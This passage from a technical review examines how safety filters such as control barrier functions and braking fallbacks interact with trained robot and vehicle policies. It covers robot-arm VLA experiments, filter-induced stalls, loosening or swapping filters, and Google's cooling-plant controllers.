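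Splitting the constraint is harder for vehicles that need time to brake. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, built a filter for simulated cars that checks whether they can all still stop without colliding. With each constraint simply split in half, 4 of 60 runs reached states where the filter could no longer guarantee a safe stop, though no collision followed. A more careful split kept the guarantee in every run.

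On a simulated roundabout, their central filter exceeded its 100 ms time limit with 20 or more cars. The divided filter took 8 ms on average with 50 cars, because each car considers only the neighbours it could reach. Both versions prevented every collision, and the divided one reduced average speed by at most 5%. The divided filter requires each car to broadcast its position, speed and route at every step, whereas the drones in the other study exchanged no messages. Its guarantee assumes that the cars' messages arrive without loss or delay.

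Xu and colleagues also retrained unsafe policies behind the divided filter, with a penalty for interventions, and then tested them with and without the filter. Retraining reduced collisions without the filter by 95%, from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, or one every 25 km. With the filter on, the retrained policies drove the routes of 1,264 recorded vehicles, 115 km in all, without a collision.

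## Adding a filter to a policy trained without one: robot arms

Many robot arms run policies that their owners did not train. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", and outputs arm movements. Its makers train it mostly by imitation. People steer arms by remote control through many tasks, and the network learns to output the movements they made. No filter runs during these demonstrations, so an engineer who wants one has to add it after training.

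A policy trained by imitation usually has narrower experience than one trained by reinforcement learning. It learns only from the positions its human demonstrators passed through, while a reinforcement learning policy makes random moves and has to recover from them. A filter may therefore disturb a reinforcement learning policy less, although in the touchdown game several policies still won less often when a filter was added after training.

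### How a correct filter can spoil a task

Suppose the demonstrators always moved the gripper in a straight line from the sponge to the basket, and a bottle now stands on that line. The policy proposes to go straight on, and the filter steers the gripper past the bottle on the left. This avoids a collision but takes the gripper 10 cm from the nearest position in the demonstrations. The policy now has to act on images and joint angles unlike those it trained on, so it may propose a poor action, such as dropping the sponge or heading back towards the bottle, which would force another correction.

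Let p₀(x) be the share of time the demonstrations spend in state x, and p_F(x) the share of time the robot spends there when the policy runs behind the filter F. Let e(x) be the policy's error in that state, meaning how far its proposal is from one that would complete the task. Then

average error on the training data = Σ p₀(x)·e(x)

average error behind the filter = Σ p_F(x)·e(x)

Training reduces only the first sum. Where p₀(x) is zero, the error can be large without affecting that sum, and the filter sends the robot to such states. The filter's proof doesn't help, because it guarantees only that the executed action is safe, not that the next proposal will be good.

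### A sponge, a drawer and an obstacle

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a real arm. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on two tabletop tasks: putting a sponge into a basket and pushing a drawer shut. An obstacle stood on the direct path in every run. Their CBF filter located the obstacle with a colour and depth camera, enclosed it and the gripper in ellipsoids, and kept the two ellipsoids apart.

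The ordinary training data consisted of 200 demonstrations per task, with obstacles on the table but never in the way. Two other data sets replaced 150 of these with more varied ones. In one, the demonstrator took curved or sideways-shifted paths with nothing blocking the direct route. In the other, an obstacle blocked the direct route, and the demonstrator went over it or around either side. The results table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task.

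| Model and task | Ordinary data, no filter (%) | Ordinary data, filter (%) | Varied paths, filter (%) | Detours around obstacles, filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, drawer | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

Without the filter, the robot hit something in every run, so every success in the first column includes a collision. With the filter, no run had a collision. On the sponge task, π0.5 succeeded six times without the filter and once with it. That is an improvement if a collision makes a run worthless, because none of the six successes would count, but it is a loss if the obstacle is something harmless to knock over, such as a cardboard box.

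With 20 runs, the drop from six successes to one could be chance, but π0.5 also fell from nine successes to one on the drawer. The filter affected GR00T less. GR00T completed the sponge task one more time with the filter than without it, and its drop from 14 successes to eight on the drawer could also be chance. How much a filter reduces task success therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the filter.

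### What varied demonstrations change

All the policies in the table trained on 200 demonstrations per task, so the improvement came from the variety of the data, not its quantity. On the sponge task, success also rose when Huang and colleagues increased the number of different detours from one to three while keeping the amount of data the same. Detours from one task also helped on another. When they trained π0.5 on 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations and 100 detours from the sponge task, it closed the drawer in 65% of filtered runs, compared with 5% for ordinary data alone.

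They explain the improvement with a short proof about the gap between two distributions, which they define as the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. Let p₁ be the distribution of states in the new demonstrations and β their share of the data. Then

gap(mixture, p_F) ≤ (1 − β)·gap(p₀, p_F) + β·gap(p₁, p_F)

So if the new demonstrations are closer than the ordinary ones to the filtered robot's behavior, adding any share of them narrows the gap. For example, the gripper's positions might fall into a straight lane, a left lane and a right lane. If ordinary demonstrations are all in the straight lane, while the filtered robot spends 40% of its time there and 30% in each of the others, the gap is 1.2. New demonstrations split evenly between left and right have a gap of 0.8. If they make up three quarters of the data, as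 in the experiment, the mixture's gap is 0.3.

An engineer can't check the condition in advance, because p_F depends on the policy, the filter and the obstacles. The proof also treats p_F as fixed, although retraining changes the policy and therefore where the filtered robot goes.

That change was probably large. Huang and colleagues also ran the retrained π0.5 policies on the sponge task without the filter. The policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs and the one trained on detours in 65%, whereas the policy trained on ordinary data had collided every time. So the filter must have had less to correct after retraining. Some of the improvement in the table may come from needing fewer corrections, and some from behaving better after them. The paper doesn't report the number of interventions, which would help to separate the two.

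The same test also shows the risk of removing the filter from a policy that works well with it. Without the filter, the two policies collided in 20% and 35% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in 50% and 65% of runs with unfamiliar ones. With the filter on, neither policy collided in any run in either setting. They also remained competent, and in each unfamiliar setting, policies trained on varied data completed at least 20 percentage points more runs than those trained on ordinary data.

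### Filters that improve the task

A filter added after training can also raise task success. *VLSA* (2025) introduced the filter design that Huang and colleagues used, and reports tests of it on π0.5 over 1,600 simulated runs with an obstacle near the target or on the arm's path. The filter raised average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without it, the arm often knocked over the obstacle, which made the task impossible by hiding or blocking the object the arm was supposed to pick up.

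On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers observed that the filter could push the arm into positions rarely found in its training data, such as unusually high ones, and the arm then failed to get back to its goal. A long task gives the filter more chances to do this. The filter was also less reliable in these simulations than on Huang and colleagues' table, with 68.9% of runs free of collisions. It sometimes estimated the obstacle's position or size incorrectly, and it protected only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could still hit things.

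*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on the same tasks with two filters. One guarded against a single obstacle, and the other treated every object except the current target as an obstacle. On long tasks with stationary obstacles, the single-obstacle filter left success almost unchanged, while the broader filter lowered it from 58.5% to 49.0% at one difficulty level and from 47.0% to 35.0% at another. This fits the idea that more corrections do more harm, although the broader filter also had to identify the target and may sometimes have misidentified it.

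Another approach is to correct the plan while the model is still making it. π0.5 starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of ten actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) checks the predicted path after each step and makes the smallest change that avoids a collision. The model then continues refining from the corrected plan, so the later actions can adapt to the detour. On long tasks, with both methods controlling only the gripper's position, this succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the *VLSA* filter. Part of the difference may come from earlier warning, because this method checks ten actions ahead and the *VLSA* filter checks only the next one.

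### Braking along the planned path

All these filters move the arm off its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built one that only slows the arm down. Their policy also proposes several actions at once, and the filter joins them into a smooth path. If q(σ) is the arm's position a fraction σ of the way along, the robot follows

position at time t = q(σ(t))

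and the filter may change only how fast σ grows. The arm reaches the same positions as it would have without the filter, but later. For this to keep the policy on familiar ground, slow movement must not itself be unfamiliar, so Römer and colleagues gave the policy images and joint angles but no velocities.

The safety check works like Simplex, with braking along the path as the fallback. The filter calculates all the space the arm could occupy during its next short movement and the stop after it, and all the space a nearby person's hand could reach in that time, given a maximum speed. If the two spaces overlap, the arm carries out the last stop that passed this check. In tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the filter allows it below an energy limit.

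In one test, a real arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. Over 30 runs, the policy completed the task 77% of the time without a filter but broke the safety rule in every run. With the braking filter, it succeeded 80% of the time and never broke the rule. With a CBF filter, which pushed the arm away from the person, it succeeded only 43% of the time. In the recorded gripper paths, the arm left the region covered by the demonstrations and often failed to return, which is direct evidence of the shift from p₀ to p_F.

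The difference was even larger in simulation, where a ball moved across the table during three pick-and-place tasks. Average success was 69% with braking and 4% with the CBF filter. Braking barely reduced success, since the same controller reached 70% without it. Römer and colleagues tested only one CBF design, and others might do better.

Braking is enough when the obstacle will leave by itself and the robot is safe standing still. If a hand crosses the arm's path for two seconds, the arm finishes about two seconds late. But the obstacles in Huang and colleagues' tests never moved, so an arm that could only brake would have stopped in front of them until time ran out, avoiding collisions but completing no tasks. The robot has to go around such obstacles, and its policy must still perform well along the detour. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work and suggest that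 the robot plan a new path.

### Resting points that the filter creates

Better training data won't solve every problem of this kind, because a CBF filter can also trap a controller whose proposals are good everywhere. Suppose a small robot can move in any direction on a floor, and its controller always proposes to head straight for the goal, which works every time if there are no obstacles. Now put a wide box with a flat side between the robot and the goal. When the robot reaches that side, the filter removes the part of the proposed velocity that points into the box, and the remaining part slides the robot along the side until the goal is directly across the box. There the whole proposed velocity points into the box, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stands still forever.

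Control engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) mentions nearly the same case, in which a square robot stalls beside a wide obstacle with its goal on the other side. A round obstacle also has a point where the robot would stand still, but it is less of a problem because a robot slightly to one side of that point slides away and continues to the goal.

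*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that these resting points always lie on the edge of the safe set. If the robot sets its velocity directly and the filter picks the safe velocity closest to the one the controller requested, they occur where the controller drives the robot straight at that edge. Under mild conditions, a single obstacle on a plane creates at least one resting point. Changing α, the constant that determines how early the filter intervenes, doesn't remove it.

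An engineer can make the resting points unstable, so that the slightest deviation frees the robot. Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* by tuning a simple controller and its filter together. In a simulated scene with five obstacles, the original pair had three stable resting points. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and every run they sampled reached the goal. This amounts to training the controller with its filter, which differs from adding a filter to a finished policy.

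A filter can also keep a machine from settling into steady motion. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) modelled a car that returns to driving straight by itself at any speed. They added a filter to limit its sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, to 2 degrees on one side. At 10 m/s, the filtered car always straightened out. At 30 m/s, a car that started with no sideslip recovered only if it was initially rotating at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter kept the sideslip within its limit by steering harder and harder while the car spun faster and faster.

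The reason is that steering to reduce the sideslip also makes the car rotate. At high speed this rotation soon increases the sideslip again, so the filter has to steer further the same way. In this model the problem begins above 12.9 m/s, so tests in a car park might never reveal it.

Kiss and colleagues found an example with three state variables instead of two in which the filter creates a permanent cycle. The machine would settle down if it always followed the equations for an active filter, or always those for an inactive one. But switching between them kept it circling in every computed run that started outside a narrow region around its target.

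Resting points may also explain some of π0.5's failures behind the filter. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to unfamiliar states, but a stall is also most likely when a policy trained to go straight to its goal has an obstacle directly in the way. Varied demonstrations would help in both cases, since a policy that has learned several routes is less likely to push straight at the obstacle. The filter's log could be used to tell the two explanations apart. A stalled arm stands still while the policy keeps proposing nearly the same push into the obstacle, whereas an arm in an unfamiliar state keeps moving, but the policy's proposals no longer lead towards the goal.

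## Loosening or swapping the filter under a trained policy

Engineers who keep a filter may still have to loosen, tighten or replace it, and the change may put the policy in states it has never encountered.

### A looser limit on the car

In training, the car's filter was set for 4 m/s² of braking, so it allowed at most 12 m/s at 18 m from the wall. After a brake upgrade, the engineers raise the setting to 6.25 m/s², which raises the limit at 18 m to √(2 × 6.25 × 18) = 15 m/s. With a long enough run-up, a policy that always proposes full throttle will now pass that point at 15 m/s, a speed the car never reached there in training.

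Suppose the route turns into a side road 18 m before the wall, and the policy steers while the filter changes only the speed. The bend needs 56% more sideways grip at 15 m/s than at 12 m/s, because the force grows with the square of the speed. If the policy steers as it learned to at 12 m/s, the car may run wide and miss the side road. The filter's condition would still hold, because it concerns only the distance to the wall, so the car would stop safely before the wall but off its route.

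That is a loss of performance, whereas a loss of safety would come from an error in the filter's braking figure, which better steering practice would not fix. If the new brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car doing 15 m/s needs 28 m to stop and hits the wall at 9 m/s.

A policy that had learned to brake by itself at the old limit would behave the same under either filter, so it would gain no time from the upgrade and would not crash if the new figure were wrong.

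The old filter's log therefore puts an upper bound on how many runs a looser filter can change. Suppose the new filter allows every action the old one allowed, and both leave allowed actions alone. Each run then goes as before until the first action the old filter would have corrected. If the old filter intervened in 2% of runs, the new one can alter at most about 2% under the same conditions. It can alter every run of the full-throttle car, because the old filter intervened in all of them. The log gives no such bound for a stricter filter, which may correct actions the old one allowed.

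### Tighter limits, new fallbacks and new corrections

Other changes to the car's filter can also cost safety, performance or both.

| Change | Possible loss of safety | Possible loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limit, assuming 3 m/s² | A car doing 12 m/s at 18 m during the changeover is already over the new limit of 10.4 m/s | The car drives more slowly, even on a dry road |
| Gentler fallback, braking at 3 m/s² | With the old takeover point, the car needs 24 m, has 18 m, and hits the wall at 6 m/s | With a corrected takeover point, the filter intervenes earlier |
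| Barrier filter with α = 1 instead of switching | None, if it guards the same safe set and answers in time | The car has to brake at 10 m/s, where it could previously keep accelerating |

The gentler fallback is the easiest of these to get wrong, because it invalidates the old recovery region and an engineer might regard it as a comfort setting. The tighter limit is dangerous mainly if someone activates it while the car is moving. Several tight limits together can also leave no permitted action, as happened in the cooling plants described below.

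### Experiments with a fixed policy

Few published studies seem to have trained a policy behind one filter and then run it behind another. Hamilton and colleagues trained policies behind each of four filters, but ran each of these policies only with its own filter or with none. Wu and colleagues call it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Their tournament supports this only indirectly, because the policies they compared with their own had trained without any filter. The available evidence comes from switching one filter on and off, and from putting different filters around a policy that trained with none.

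In an early example of on/off testing, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (*ShieldNN*, 2020) trained simulated cars to drive along a curved road with pedestrians standing in it. Their barrier filter corrected only the steering. They trained one agent in each of three ways and tested each for 200 runs with the filter off and 200 with it on. They then repeated the tests with the pedestrians moved a metre or two from their usual places.

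| Training | Runs with a collision, filter off (%) | Filter off, pedestrians shifted (%) | Filter on, either test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 99.5 | 79.5 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5 | 34 | 0 |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44 | 60 | 0 |

Without the filter, the agent trained with it hit pedestrians about five times as often as the agent trained without it. Each row reports a single agent, so part of this gap may be luck. The agent trained without a filter also did much worse when the pedestrians moved, so it had partly learned where they usually stood.

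With the filter on, both agents that had trained with pedestrians completed the whole route in every run. Adding a filter after training therefore did not reduce task performance here, although it did in several of the robot-arm tests. One likely reason is that the car had little to do after a correction except return to its lane, whereas an arm pushed off its path still has to grasp something.

As a side effect of the filter, the agent using it was hitting the curb in 30% of runs by the end of training, compared with 8% for the agent without it. Ferlez and colleagues explain that steering away from a pedestrian makes the car more likely to reach the edge of the road. The filter's safety condition didn't cover hitting the curb, just as it didn't cover the missed side road.

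### The same safety estimate with a different correction

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of the correction rule. A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The arm ran a diffusion policy, a network that learns from demonstrations and turns random numbers into actions step by step. It often spilled the sweets because some of its demonstrations were unsafe. The policy stayed the same throughout, and each filter had 60 runs, 20 from each of three starting positions.

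| Filter around the policy | Spilled (%) | Stalled (%) | Lifted safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switches to a fallback, smooth safety estimate | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Picks a nearby safe action, abrupt safety estimate | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Picks a nearby safe action, smooth safety estimate | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The two filters with the smooth estimate differ only in what they do with an unsafe proposal. With the switching filter, the policy stalled where it would have spilled, because the fallback kept the bag safe without lifting it. The other filter changed the action only as far as necessary, and the policy could often continue from there. The three filters would have looked equal if compared on spills alone, although one doubled the rate of successful lifts.

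The smooth estimate also mattered because it let the filter distinguish slightly riskier actions from slightly safer ones while there was still time for a small correction. The filter estimates safety from camera images and is usually trained on images labelled "spilled" and "not spilled". This produces a score that is nearly flat on each side of the boundary and jumps at it, so every candidate action looks about equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps the score's slope moderate. In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest jump in the score between two steps by 86%.

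The filter's benefit depended on what the policy did next. The best filter raised safe lifts from 0% to 100% in a starting state where the policy always spilled. It reached only 40% in another, where the policy grasped the bag in several ways, and the remaining runs stalled. The researchers observed that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into states that the policy's demonstrations didn't cover.

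### When the filter is out of distribution

A new policy can also take a learned filter outside the distribution of its training data, where the filter may do more harm than good. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block resting on the bottom one.

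Their filters relied on a *world model*, a network that predicts an action's outcome from camera images. They trained it on 3,000 recorded runs of a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. They then applied the filters to that policy and to a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe runs. The table gives the share of runs that ended in failure, such as a falling block.

| Policy | No filter (%) | Standard learned filter (%) | Filter that also avoids uncertain outcomes (%) |
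|---|---|---|---|
| The policy whose runs trained the world model | 41 | 30 | 20 |
| Diffusion policy | 44 | 51 | 15 |

The standard filter made the familiar policy safer but the unfamiliar diffusion policy less safe. The main test used 1,000 starting positions. If the diffusion policy was tested on as many, the rise of seven percentage points in its failures is unlikely to be due to chance. In a harder version of the test, with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, its failures rose from 58% to 62%, which could be due to chance.

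The world model's errors support this explanation. Its average error was about 50% higher on the diffusion policy's unfiltered runs than on those of the policy it had learned from.

Seo and colleagues demonstrated such errors in a simpler simulation. They trained a world model on data from a car that never entered one forbidden area. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow the dangerous action. It may also choose a dangerous fallback, since it uses the same model to select one. In the harder block task, the standard filter detected the danger too late and then moved the arm abruptly, which also led to failures.

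Their improved filter uses five extra networks that each predict the next state. The networks tend to disagree where data are sparse, and the filter treats strong disagreement as a failure. This cut the diffusion policy's failures to 15%, but timeouts rose from 4% to 28%. Success rose only from 52% to 57%, so most of the prevented failures became timeouts.

The researchers set the disagreement threshold using runs like those in the training data. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar behaviour. The robot can also halt and ask for help when the networks disagree even about the fallback action. An engineer who puts a new policy behind a learned filter could log this disagreement as an early warning.

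In the bag-lifting study, Nakamura and colleagues found a related problem with how such filters are trained. A filter usually trains with its own cautious fallback, which may never grasp the bag, so its training data includes few of the actions that a task policy proposes. When they trained a filter this way and replayed a fixed unsafe lift through it, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. Taking half of the training runs from a task policy made the filter more accurate. A later update to the policy could bring the problem back, even if the filter stays the same.

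### Cooling plants whose limits changed during operation

Google gave a learned controller deliberately narrow limits and planned to widen them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that cools several of the company's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the best settings that satisfy a list of safety constraints. The local control system then checks those settings against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the learned controller breaks a constraint, or an operator turns it off, the plant returns to its ordinary rules.

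Gamble and Gao acknowledge that the narrow limits reduced energy savings somewhat, and say that Google would widen the limits as the technology matured. They don't say how wide the limits were or what test would justify widening them. Savings had already grown from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which they attribute to more data, so a controller can improve a good deal before anyone loosens its limits.

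Whether the data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning is disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out because the public record doesn't rule out ordinary predictive control. The survey does count a later project with a similar core algorithm, by Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month trials on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller used 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based one at the university and 13% less at the other site.

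It had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. At each step it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the first kind. Ten networks then predicted the consequences of each. With m as their average prediction for a measurement, s as the spread between them and u as the limit, the controller kept a combination only if

m + s ≤ u

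For example, if the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.7 with a spread of 0.5, the sum is 45.2 and the controller rejects the combination. If an engineer raises the limit to 46, the controller can use that combination at the next step without retraining.

The constraints changed during the project. At some steps they conflicted and left no allowed action, so control went back to the old controller until an operator flipped a switch. Several times, the team noticed that the old controller had taken actions that the learned one would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Each time, the team worked with Trane to relax the constraints. They also changed the software between the learned controller and the equipment several times during the trials, which is close to swapping a filter during operation.

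The controller still saved energy, but we can't tell from the trials what each change did. The weather varied, and Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day and had no time to test the changes separately. Mistakes also did less harm than they would in a car or an aircraft. Small violations of the measurement limits were acceptable, and the old controller exceeded some of those limits too.

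The old controller had used many of the same settings over and over, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore the settings and predict from the plant's state alone. The team eventually discarded those records, although it had about ten times as many of them as it had from the learned controller. Loosening any narrow limit poses a similar difficulty, because data from a plant that always runs within the limit can provide little information about what happens outside it.

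A filter can change without anyone editing it. At one point, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the main pipe. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F over the limit until the networks learned from new data.

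### Preparing a policy for a different filter

Engineers who expect to change the filter can vary it during training. For the car, they could pick a random braking figure between 3 and 7 m/s² for each run. The car would then pass the side road at speeds of up to almost 16 m/s and practise the turn at all of them. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who varied their robot's simulated dynamics instead of the filter by adding random noise. The policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward lost the least when they disturbed the dynamics in testing. Varied training could plausibly help with a new filter too, but they didn't test that.

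Zhang and colleagues' method changes the filter during training. Their learned filter starts out leaving actions almost unchanged and becomes stricter as training puts more weight on safety. The policy trains behind each version in turn, with the filter fixed during each policy update. Their good results show that a policy can adapt to a gradually tightening filter, provided it is still learning. They deployed the policy with the final version, so the results don't show how it would cope with a later change.

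When the filter varies randomly, the policy has no information about which version is active. Oh and colleagues proved that a policy can reach the best safe return without information about its filter, but their theorem assumes a single filter that never changes. With several filters, the same proposal in the same state can have different results. At 13 m/s and 18 m from the wall, proposing full throttle makes the car accelerate if the filter assumes it can brake at 6.25 m/s², but makes it brake if the filter assumes 4 m/s². The policy can't plan its approach to the side road without information about which will happen.

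The engineers can solve this by giving the policy the limit as an input. They train π(x, b) instead of π(x), where b is the filter's braking figure, and enter the current value of b during operation. The next state then depends only on x, b and the proposed action, so the problem is an ordinary decision process again. The policy can approach the side road at 12 m/s under one setting and slow down in time for the turn under another. It should be reliable only for values of b within its training range. The input also doesn't improve safety if b is wrong, because the policy and the filter will then both use the wrong figure.

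Luo and colleagues got a similar effect by applying the limits when the controller chose its settings. Their approach suits a cooling plant, where the controller has up to a minute to compare 100,000 options. A car or a walking robot that must act many times a second would more likely need a policy that takes the limit as an input.

Another precaution is to loosen the filter in steps and log every intervention. Raising b from 4 to 4.5 and then to 5 lifts the permitted speed at 18 m from 12 to 12.7 and then 13.4 m/s. Whenever the filter applies full braking, the log records the car's actual deceleration. If the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the engineers will find this out under the old limit, before they rely on 6.25. Even with these measurements, small steps are worthwhile because a stop from 15 m/s puts 56% more heat into the brakes than one from 12, and hot brakes may be weaker.

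The engineers can also compute the new filter's decisions without carrying them out. The car's behaviour will change wherever the old filter corrects an action that the new one would have allowed. The comparison covers only the first such change in a run, because the old filter's correction then puts the car in a different state from the one it would have reached under the new filter. To find out what the policy does after that, the engineers need simulation or cautious runs with the new limit.

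The most direct way to recover lost performance is to retrain the policy with the new filter in place. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training on the filtered system improved final performance and reduced chatter, and an existing policy may need only brief retraining. Ferlez and colleagues moved two of their simulated cars to a different road and gave them 500 more training runs, after 6,000 originally. With the filter on, the cars then hit no pedestrians and completed 98% and 97% of the new route. Because the road had changed and the filter had not, a new filter might need more or less retraining. On an aircraft, retraining would cost far less than recertifying the changed filter.

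Retraining can make a wrong filter more dangerous. Suppose the simulator also assumes 6.25 m/s² while the real brakes still deliver 4. A policy that braked by itself at the old limit would have been safe behind the faulty filter. After retraining, it learns to save time by braking later, and it passes the 18 m mark at 15 m/s with too little room to stop. The engineers therefore need to measure the real brakes before retraining the policy.
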